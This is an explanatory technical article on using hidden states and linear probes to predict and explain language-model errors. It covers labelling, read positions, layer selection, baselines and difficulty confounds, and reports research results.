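# Using hidden states and probes to explain language model errors

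## Hidden states and what counts as explaining an error

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot answers questions by repeating this step. Some of its answers are wrong, as when it names the wrong city or drops a digit in a sum. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record the long lists of numbers it computes along the way, called hidden states, and some researchers use them to work out what went wrong. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a hidden state. In this research, that property is usually whether the answer is right.

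The wording of an answer often reveals little about whether it is right. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared what models wrote about their solutions to mathematics problems with what a probe could recover from the hidden states. The models' stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones, and the probe distinguished the two far better. Whether this explains the errors is a separate question, and a central one in this subject.

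### One question through a transformer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" The right answer is Hartford. Suppose a model answers New Haven.

The model is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each one. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds its output to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position as

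$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state: the vector for one token position after layer $\ell$.

The attention term adds information from other positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights, which sum to 1, to the current position and all earlier ones, passes those positions' vectors through a linear map, and adds their weighted sum to the current vector. This is how information about "Connecticut" reaches the question mark at the end. The feed-forward term uses only the current position's vector, which it multiplies by a matrix, passes through a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a memory lookup, in which patterns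 in the incoming vector retrieve stored vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that because each layer adds to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer actively cancels it.

Meta's widely studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. An eight-token question therefore produces 256 hidden states, or about a million numbers, in one pass through the model. Most studies look at very few of them, and a common choice is those at the last token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) explains that attention runs only backwards, so only the last position can draw on the whole question.

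That last position also produces the answer. The output layer rescales its final hidden state $h_L$ (the step LN, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are scores, or logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If "New" has a logit of 7 and the first token of "Hartford" a logit of 6, then "New" is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as probable. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a model can give a wrong answer by chance even when the right token is the most probable. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. Once "New" is in the text, "Haven" is easy to predict, so the pass to examine is the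 one that produced "New".

Setting the rescaling aside, Ferrando and colleagues use this addition to split the logit of any token into a sum of contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector. A researcher can then measure how much a given layer directly raised or lowered the logit of "Hartford".

### Properties as directions

Why should a property like "this answer is wrong" take any simple form in 4,096 numbers? The output layer offers a hint. Each logit is the dot product of the rescaled hidden state with a row of $W_U$, so "Hartford comes next" corresponds to a direction by construction. The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to other properties and to earlier layers. Its standard illustration comes from work on word vectors in 2013:

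$$\mathrm{emb}(\text{king}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \mathrm{emb}(\text{man}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{woman})$$

The step from the male word to the female one is roughly the same vector in both pairs.

The linear representation hypothesis is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false because several models represent the days of the week as a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for features that are not directions. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers make the claim for one feature, at one place in one model, over one dataset.

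A poor probe score can mean that the researcher probed for the wrong property. In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes for whether stones were black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

The word "direction" can also mean either a probe's weights, which measure a property, or a steering vector, which is a displacement that researchers add to a hidden state. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the two behave differently under a change of units. If the scale of one coordinate doubles, the steering vector's value on that coordinate doubles too, but the probe's weight on it must halve to keep the same score. So pushing a hidden state along a probe's weights is not guaranteed to be the right way to change what the probe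 measures.

Most studies grade their probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a probe that scores answers for how likely they are to be wrong might give two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in all but the pair with 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers with a score of 0.9 are wrong nine times in ten.

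Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes of this kind in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They tested them on image-recognition networks and found that deeper layers separated the classes better. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added an extra output to a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. Read at the last token, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA questions, but they had retrained the whole model for the purpose, so this was more than a probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a direction for truth without any labels by requiring a statement and its negation to have opposite truth values. Yes-or-no answers taken from this direction beat the models' ordinary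 answers by 4% on average across six models and ten datasets. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found more truth directions and discovered that probes trained on plain statements can fail on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (2024) explained this failure with two directions, one for truth in general and one that flips under negation. Poulis and colleagues have since traced the two-direction picture to the particular layer that its proponents examined, and Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, examines how many dimensions truth needs across 14 models. Most of this work concerns statements that a model reads, but an analysis of errors needs a different property, the correctness of the model's own answers.

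### Four claims about a wrong answer

A researcher who has the hidden states that produced "New Haven" can make four claims about that output, each harder to support than the previous one.

| Grade | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | A hidden state predicts that the answer is wrong | A good score on answers kept out of the probe's training, and a margin over baselines that use no hidden states |
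| 2. Error type | It shows what kind of error this is | Types that the researcher defined without the probe, and a separate score for each |
| 3. Location | It shows where the computation failed | A point up to which the right value is decodable and after which it is missing or has no effect, in the run that went wrong |
| 4. Causal test | Changing it changes the answer as predicted | A rerun of the same prompt with the hidden state edited, next to control edits of similar size |

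There is plenty of good evidence that hidden states can be used to predict errors. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on the tokens that contain the answer itself (such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence) and reached an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.83 for Llama3-8b-instruct. The best score from the models' logits was 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, so the margin for Llama is fairly small. A high score could also mean that models get hard questions wrong and the probe detects hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues checked their own predictor for this by taking two models with different training data and looking only at questions that one answered correctly and the other did not. Each model's predictor gave slightly higher scores to the questions its own model got right (0.46 against 0.41 for one model, and 0.48 against 0.41 for the other).

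To classify errors, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions by the pattern of the answers. Their probes were good at identifying questions with more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) but poor at identifying those where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). This weakness matters because stable, confident errors most need explaining. If "New Haven" appeared in 25 of 30 samples, we could rule out an unlucky draw, but we still wouldn't know whether the model lacks the fact or has it and fails to use it.

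Predicting an error and identifying its type both place an answer in a group. If answers with similar hidden states are usually wrong, that is a good reason to distrust "New Haven", but it doesn't explain how the model produced that answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction using a ladder of questions from the theory of causation. The lowest rung asks whether A is associated with B, the next asks whether changing A changes B, and the top asks whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on a higher one. Probe scores are evidence on the lowest rung, so they are not enough to explain why a model gave a particular wrong answer, which is a question on the top rung.

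A claim about where an error arose at least describes events inside the run that failed. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials where the model picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 73.9% of them, about 37 times the chance rate. In those trials, information about the right value reached the final layer but did not determine the output. The figure describes the errors as a group, though, and the probe also missed in about a quarter of them. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) uses a stricter procedure that tests whether the right answer is decodable, then whether the model's own output layer exposes it, and then whether a small correction to the output scores, made without access to the labels, recovers it example by example. For long chains of reasoning, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes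 for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that people can also disagree about which step is wrong.

Finding where a model loses the right value doesn't explain an error until a causal test shows that the hidden state there affected the answer. The value may be decodable at layer 20 and gone by layer 25 without layer 20 having had any influence on the answer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model need not rely on a feature just because it is decodable. With greedy decoding, the same prompt normally gives the same run, so a researcher can test for influence by repeating the Connecticut question with one hidden state changed and seeing whether the model answers "Hartford". The researcher has to predict the result beforehand, because a large enough change to the hidden state will alter almost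 any answer. Joshi and colleagues hold that claims about what would have happened in a single case remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and that a successful edit on one prompt is not by itself evidence about other prompts.

Yuan and colleagues give the clearest example of a probe that predicts errors well but fails a causal test. Their probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.956 on held-out problems. When they removed the probe's direction from the hidden states during generation, accuracy rose from 53% to 56% at best and fell to 47% at the strongest setting. When they replaced hidden states with those from a correct solution to the same problem, accuracy dropped from 65% to 35%. They concluded that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. This is probably right for this probe, but the evidence is less clear than their conclusion implies. Mixing in half of a correct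 solution's hidden states reduced accuracy to zero and made the output incoherent, which suggests the edit was too crude to be a useful test. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems that the model only sometimes solved.

### Why the work uses small open-weight models

Testing any of these claims requires access to the hidden states, and the causal test also requires changing them while the model runs. Companies that sell access to a model generally return only text, perhaps with some token probabilities. Orgad and colleagues say their method is restricted for this reason to open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, for anyone to download. "Small" here means up to about 8 billion of these numbers, or parameters. At two bytes each, 8 billion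 parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics card.

Collecting hidden states on that scale takes little compute. *Truth is Universal* ran about 45,000 statements through LLaMA3-8B in under two hours on one GPU. Causal tests take more, since replacing each of the 256 hidden states in the Connecticut example once, to see which of them matter, requires 256 runs for a single wrong answer. Some small models are published with copies saved throughout training. Wang and colleagues used 19 such copies from each of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, to track when particular concepts became decodable. A company can do all of this on its own closed models, as Kadavath and colleagues did at Anthropic with a 52-billion-parameter model, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same model.

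## Labelling the errors and choosing which state to read

A probe learns from examples, so researchers must first label each of the model's answers right or wrong. Studies often use thousands of answers, too many to check by hand, so most researchers use a program to compare each one with a reference answer. The program mislabels some answers, and the probe can learn those mistakes too.

### Grading by string, by model and by hand

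The simplest program for labelling errors checks whether the model's output contains the reference answer. Orgad and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the reference appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They checked the results by hand and found the rule reliable on all but one of their datasets, where it marked some correct answers as wrong.

Many other studies use ROUGE-L, a score that comes from the grading of summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that sequence has $m$ words, then

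$$P = \frac{m}{\text{words in answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{\text{words in reference}}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and an answer counts as wrong if $F$ falls below a threshold, often 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this misfires. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a correct twelve-word sentence ending in "1813". The reference was just "1813", so $P$ is 1/12, $R$ is 1 and $F$ is 0.15, which makes the answer wrong. Another answer gave "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so $F$ is 0.5 and the answer passes.

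The ROUGE-L rule penalises long answers most. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, it put the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct at 7.8%, while a GPT-4o-mini judge put it at 39.0%. Answer length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.934 against the ROUGE-L labels, but only 0.634 against the judge's. A probe could also score well on the ROUGE-L labels by tracking length. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that rule-of-thumb labels can create a probe signal that persists on new data.

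Random mislabelling does the opposite and hides a real signal. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, a fraction $b$ of those labelled right are really wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the probe's score. A probe with a true AUROC of $A$ will then appear to have

$$A' = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(1 - a - b)$$

With one label in ten wrong on each side, a true 0.90 shows up as 0.82.

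A language model acting as judge can recognise a paraphrase, but its labels depend on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares seven judges with a person who graded 900 answers from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-5.4 was told to check whether the reference supported the answer, it rejected 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral-7B, for a kappa of 0.02. Most of the wrong rejections came from true details that a short reference doesn't mention. When it was told to check whether the answer was factually correct, kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 0.7 with both sets of instructions.

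Small judge models did worse, which matters to anyone who wants to run the whole analysis on one graphics card. Even with the better instructions, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B reached kappas between 0.43 and 0.62. ROUGE-L, with thresholds tuned on other answers from the same model, scored 0.35 to 0.47.

Two human annotators in the same study also disagreed on some of the 300 answers they both labelled, though their kappa of 0.81 was higher than any automatic method achieved. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined cases from two summarisation datasets in which language models disagreed with the published human labels. The models' measured accuracy rose after reviewers corrected those labels. Valjakka and colleagues recommend first testing any automatic grader on a small set of hand-graded answers, which seems the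 least a probing study should do.

### Refusals need their own label

A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may reply "I don't have enough information", which names neither the right city nor a wrong one. Researchers label such replies in incompatible ways. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as errors. *CHORD* (2026), a method for detecting false answers, labels them separately at first and then groups them with correct answers, while Orgad and colleagues exclude them.

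Counting refusals as errors can change the results substantially. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 692 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included five worked examples. These refusals made up about 27% of the responses the study counted as errors in that setting. Refusals are also easy for a probe to detect. Orgad and colleagues could identify the questions that a model usually refuses with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. A probe trained on a label that combines refusals with false answers can therefore score well by detecting refusals, even if it is poor at detecting false answers.

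Researchers also can't group refusals with wrong answers and separate them later by the model's confidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B assigns high probability to the words of its refusals, much as it does to its most confident wrong answers. Kazei therefore has the judge label each answer as correct, refusal or wrong from the start.

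### Sorting errors by asking again

A researcher can sample the same question repeatedly to tell whether a wrong answer is one the model gives consistently or one of many it produces. How much the samples vary depends on the temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax, so a lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 samples per question at $T = 1$ and used probes to identify each pattern of answers from the hidden states of the greedy answer. The examples in the table come from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the scores cover four models on TriviaQA.

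| Pattern | Rule, out of 30 samples | Example | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | At least 15 refusals | – | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least 15 correct | Part of clothing that classes workers as white or blue: "collar" 30 times | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer at least 15 times | Welsh town made a World Heritage Site in 2000: "Caerleon" 29 times, "Blaenavon" (correct) once | 0.59–0.67 |
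| Two competing | One right and one wrong answer, each at least 5 times and at most 5 apart | Letter missing from the names of all US states: "Q" (correct) 15 times, "X" 15 times | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | Author of *The Kill List*: Frederick Forsyth (correct) once, more than 20 other names | 0.84–0.90 |

For Mistral-7B-Instruct, these patterns cover 96% of the errors on TriviaQA. They can overlap, since a model might give the same wrong answer in 15 of 30 samples and a dozen different names in the other 15. "Consistently correct" belongs in a table of errors because greedy decoding sometimes produces a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right.

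The consistently incorrect pattern was hard to recognise on TriviaQA. Probes scored higher on Winobias, which asks who a pronoun refers to, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, but Winobias questions have only two candidate answers. A question the model doesn't consistently get wrong is therefore usually one it consistently gets right, and the probe is doing little more than ordinary error detection. Results on arithmetic problems were mixed, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.91.

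*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the weakness on factual questions. It compared equal numbers of two kinds of error: constant errors, where all 15 samples had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer, and varying errors, where at least one sample differed. On TriviaQA, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.93 for varying errors and 0.79 for constant ones. The score for semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, fell from 0.92 to 0.52 because the samples for constant errors all agree. Varying errors became much rarer in larger models, but constant ones did not.

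Constant errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B constantly made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B constantly got wrong. When Tan and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-14B read Llama-3.1-8B's answers and added a probe on Qwen's hidden states, the score for constant errors rose from 0.79 to 0.85. So Qwen's hidden states contained some of the evidence missing from Llama's.

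But the two studies mean different things by "consistent". Suppose a model gives "New Haven" a probability of 0.6 and "Hartford" 0.4. At $T = 1$, about 18 of 30 samples are "New Haven", which is usually enough for Orgad and colleagues to call the question consistently incorrect. Tan and colleagues sample at $T = 0.5$, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them and raises "New Haven" to 0.69. The chance that all 15 of their samples are "New Haven" is $0.69^{15}$, or about 0.4%, so Tan and colleagues would almost always class the same error as inconsistent. Small samples also make it hard to distinguish an answer the model never gives from one it rarely gives. A correct answer with a probability of 2% has only a 45% chance of appearing at least once in 30 samples.

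### Where to read the hidden state

Suppose the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is New Haven, a city on the coast." A researcher could read the hidden state at the end of the question, at "Haven", or at the full stop. The researcher doesn't need to save these states while the model writes. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so one pass over the question and the finished answer recovers essentially the same vectors. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses this method to collect states at positions before and after the answer, because earlier studies disagree on which position is more informative.

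Until 2024 most studies read the last token of the question or of the response. That year, Orgad and colleagues tested the tokens that carry the answer itself, on four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and ten datasets. To find these tokens they searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they usually had Mistral-7B-Instruct copy out the short answer, and they dropped the question if five attempts failed. The AUROCs on TriviaQA were:

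| Model | End of question | Last generated token | Last token of the exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The rise from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct is the best-known of these results, but it is the largest of the four gains, and two of the others are only 0.01 and 0.02. Gains were often bigger on other tasks, and the same model rose from 0.74 to 0.92 on arithmetic. The exact answer tokens did not always give the best score. For Mistral-7B, probes scored higher at the end of the question on a test of whether one sentence follows from another (0.88 against 0.84). All these scores come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset, and the probes transferred poorly between unlike tasks.

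Later studies have supported the finding that the end of a response can be a poor place to read the hidden state. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) attributes this to the text that follows the answer, which may drift off the subject or repeat itself. It instead reads the last token of the first sentence. This requires neither the reference answer nor a second model. The position matters less when answers are short. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) compared probes before and after the answer on multiple-choice questions, using models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Reading after the answer added only 0.005 on average for instruction-tuned models and 0.030 for base models.

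The meaning of a high score also depends on which position the probe reads. At the end of the question, the model hasn't begun its answer, so the hidden state can reflect only the question and how ready the model is to answer it. The 29 runs that produced "Caerleon" and the one that produced "Blaenavon" all started from the same vector, so a probe there must give all 30 the same score. It can still predict errors before the model starts to answer. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, did this for Llama-2-7B with an average accuracy of 84% over 15 kinds of task. This figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because they left out doubtful cases by keeping only answers on which three automatic metrics agreed.

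A hidden state at "Haven" reflects the answer as well as the question, so a probe there can separate correct samples from incorrect ones, though it may do so partly from the answer's wording. Villuri and colleagues found that a classifier given ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes when transferred to new data. Position can also predict errors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that an object's position in an image caption identified invented objects about as well as methods that use the model's internal signals. The position of answer tokens varies between responses, so probes that read them should be compared with a classifier that uses position alone.

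The state at "Haven" can't have caused the model's choice, because the model computed it after "New" and "Haven" were already in the text. Explaining the error means examining the pass that ended at "is", where the model chose "New". Orgad and colleagues also probed the token before the answer, but that probe scored lower at detecting errors than the one at the answer's last token.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

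Even after choosing a position, researchers have to choose a layer, because each layer has its own hidden state. Orgad and colleagues found that middle to later layers usually work best, while Ji and colleagues got their best results from the deepest ones, so researchers generally try them all. If they then report the highest test score, that score is partly due to luck.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate for a probe that has learned nothing. On $n_1$ wrong and $n_0$ right answers, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

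$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

which is 0.041 for 100 of each. Qwen3-1.7B has 29 hidden states per token, counting the initial token vector. If their scores varied independently, the best of the 29 would lie about two standard deviations above the average, at roughly 0.58. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the real inflation is smaller, but Kazei still warns that margins within a couple of percentage points of zero may come from this selection alone.

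Measured inflation from selecting and scoring on the same data ranges from negligible to serious. Villuri and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.001 in a test where all 30 rounds of selection picked layer 18. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes for the spelling of words, reports differences of 0.001 to 0.019. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), scores on a separate test set differed from those used for selection by 4.3% on average and 14.1% at most, though the largest gap may be ordinary variation between runs. The worst figures come from models of brain recordings, not language models. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that choosing the layer on test data raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer that had seemed better than the output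 turned out to be worse.

The remedy is to choose the layer on data not used for the final score. With plenty of answers, a researcher can train probes on one set, pick the layer on a second and test that layer once on a third. With few answers, nested cross-validation uses them more efficiently. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts and sets one aside, then uses cross-validation within the other four to pick the layer, trains a new probe on all four at that layer and tests it on the fifth. The researcher repeats this with each part as the test set and reports the average score.

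The same rule applies to every other choice made by comparing scores, including the read position. Five positions and 29 layers give 145 combinations, any of which could score well by chance. All samples of one question must also stay in the same part of the data split. Otherwise the same question can appear in both the training and test data, and the probe can score well by identifying the question.

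## Training a probe and checking what it reads

Once researchers have labelled the answers and chosen where to read the hidden states, they can usually train a probe in seconds. Explaining its score takes longer, because a hidden state at the end of an answer can carry information about the question's topic, the answer's length and the model's confidence, all of which are related to whether the answer is right.

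### From hidden states to a score

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on every question, save one hidden state per answer, and pair it with a label $y$, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
2. Divide the questions, with all their answers, into training and test sets or into folds for cross-validation.
3. Standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set alone.
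4. If the vectors are very long for the number of answers, shorten them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the training vectors vary most.
5. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.
6. Apply it to the held-out answers and compute the AUROC.

For a standardised hidden state $\tilde h$, logistic regression computes

$$z = w^\top \tilde h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

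where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Fitting means finding the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

Take a hidden state of only three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). Suppose the training means are 1.0, 0.0 and 0.5 and the standard deviations are 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0. The standardised state is then (2.0, −0.5, 0.0). With weights (0.8, −0.6, 0.3) and $b = -0.5$,

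$$z = 1.6 + 0.3 + 0 - 0.5 = 1.4, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4}} \approx 0.80$$

so the probe puts the chance of an error at 80%. If the answer is wrong, its term in the sum is $-\ln p \approx 0.22$. If it is right, the term is $-\ln(1-p) \approx 1.62$, a much larger cost. Each answer pulls on the weights in proportion to $(p-y)\,\tilde h$, the slope of its term. For a wrong answer that is about (−0.40, 0.10, 0), so training raises the first weight and lowers the second.

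The penalty $\lambda$ matters because hidden states have many dimensions. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, and with that many training answers or fewer, some set of weights will almost always separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. The penalty favours small weights, and researchers choose its strength by cross-validation within the training set. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied all six steps to a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. Joining the states from three layers on all four passes gave 24,576 numbers per answer, so PCA was necessary.

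Kirin also reports mistakes that had distorted earlier results. Examples built from the same source item had appeared in both the training and the test data. Another mistake affected GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To hide the answer from the probe, Kirin had cut each solution at the first appearance of the reference number, so the place where the text ended depended on the label. Many of the labels were also wrong, because solutions that reached the limit of 224 tokens before finishing were counted as errors. Only 60.6% of answers counted as correct under that limit, but when the model had 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct.

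### Checks against simpler explanations

Even when the procedure is sound, a high score has several possible explanations. Each of these checks tests one of them:

| Check | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always predict the more common label | One label is simply much more common |
| Question text | Train a classifier on the question's words or features | The probe detects the topic or wording |
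| Output confidence | Score answers by the probability the model gave their tokens | The output probabilities already contain the signal |
| Length and format | Train on answer length, token position, number of options and source dataset | The probe detects the shape of the text |
| Question difficulty | Score each answer by how often the model fails the same question | The probe detects hard questions |
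| Shuffled labels | Retrain after randomly permuting the labels | The evaluation leaks information |
| Control task | Give each word a random label and keep it wherever the word recurs | The probe memorises its inputs |

Comparing a probe with a majority-class baseline matters most when the metric is accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts whether a hidden state from written-out reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted into a run without reasoning. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, only 17% of the states do, so a classifier that always predicts failure is right 83% of the time. That classifier's AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives every case the same score.

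A common baseline for question text is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rarer words more weight. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) used more specific features: a human difficulty rating, the topic, the problem's length, its counts of numbers, operators and equations, and which of two small models was answering. Those features alone predicted success on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen summaries of the output probabilities and hidden states over the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was −0.054 to +0.167, which is compatible with either no gain or a substantial one.

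Probes on hidden states sometimes clearly outperform text baselines. In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5 predicted how a piece of diagnostic evidence bears on a causal question with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.659. The best baseline using the model's answer scores reached 0.434, and the best text baseline reached 0.368. Baselines may be harder to beat when predicting correctness, since Kazei found that a correctness probe outperformed the strongest question-based baseline by at most about 3 percentage points.

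Researchers can measure the value of the hidden states either by comparing a probe with a baseline or by adding the hidden states to the baseline, and the results can differ. On GSM8K, a baseline of Kirin's length and confidence features reached an AUROC of 0.731, and the hidden states alone reached 0.745, only 0.014 higher. A classifier using both reached 0.797, which is 0.066 above the baseline. The hidden states and the baseline features were about equally good, but they partly caught different errors. Faults in the GSM8K labels make these values unreliable, but the example shows why a study should also report the combined score.

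Training a probe on shuffled labels tests the evaluation itself. If that probe scores well above 0.5 on held-out questions, information has leaked between the training and test data. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) also ran the opposite test. They gave their probe a feature that encoded the outcome, to confirm that the method could detect a signal when one existed. To test for information beyond difficulty, they shuffled outcomes only among attempts at the same task. This preserves each task's failure rate, so any drop in the score must come from losing information about individual attempts.

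### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Difficulty is hard to rule out with a list of features, because nobody can name everything that makes a question hard for a model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how much it can contribute with an example from AI agents, language models that work through a task in many steps. An agent attempted each of two coding tasks ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs:

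- In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 1 pair it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs both runs come from the same task, so they tie and count as half.

The AUROC is $(81 + 9)/100 = 0.90$, although the predictor has no information about any individual run.

Bulut writes the general rule as

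$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = s\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-s)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $s$ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. It is 0.18 in the example but usually far smaller. In a collection of 500 coding tasks with ten attempts each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put it at about 0.07%. Many probing studies use one answer per question, which makes $s$ zero. A pooled AUROC from such a study therefore cannot show by itself that a probe detects anything about the particular answer.

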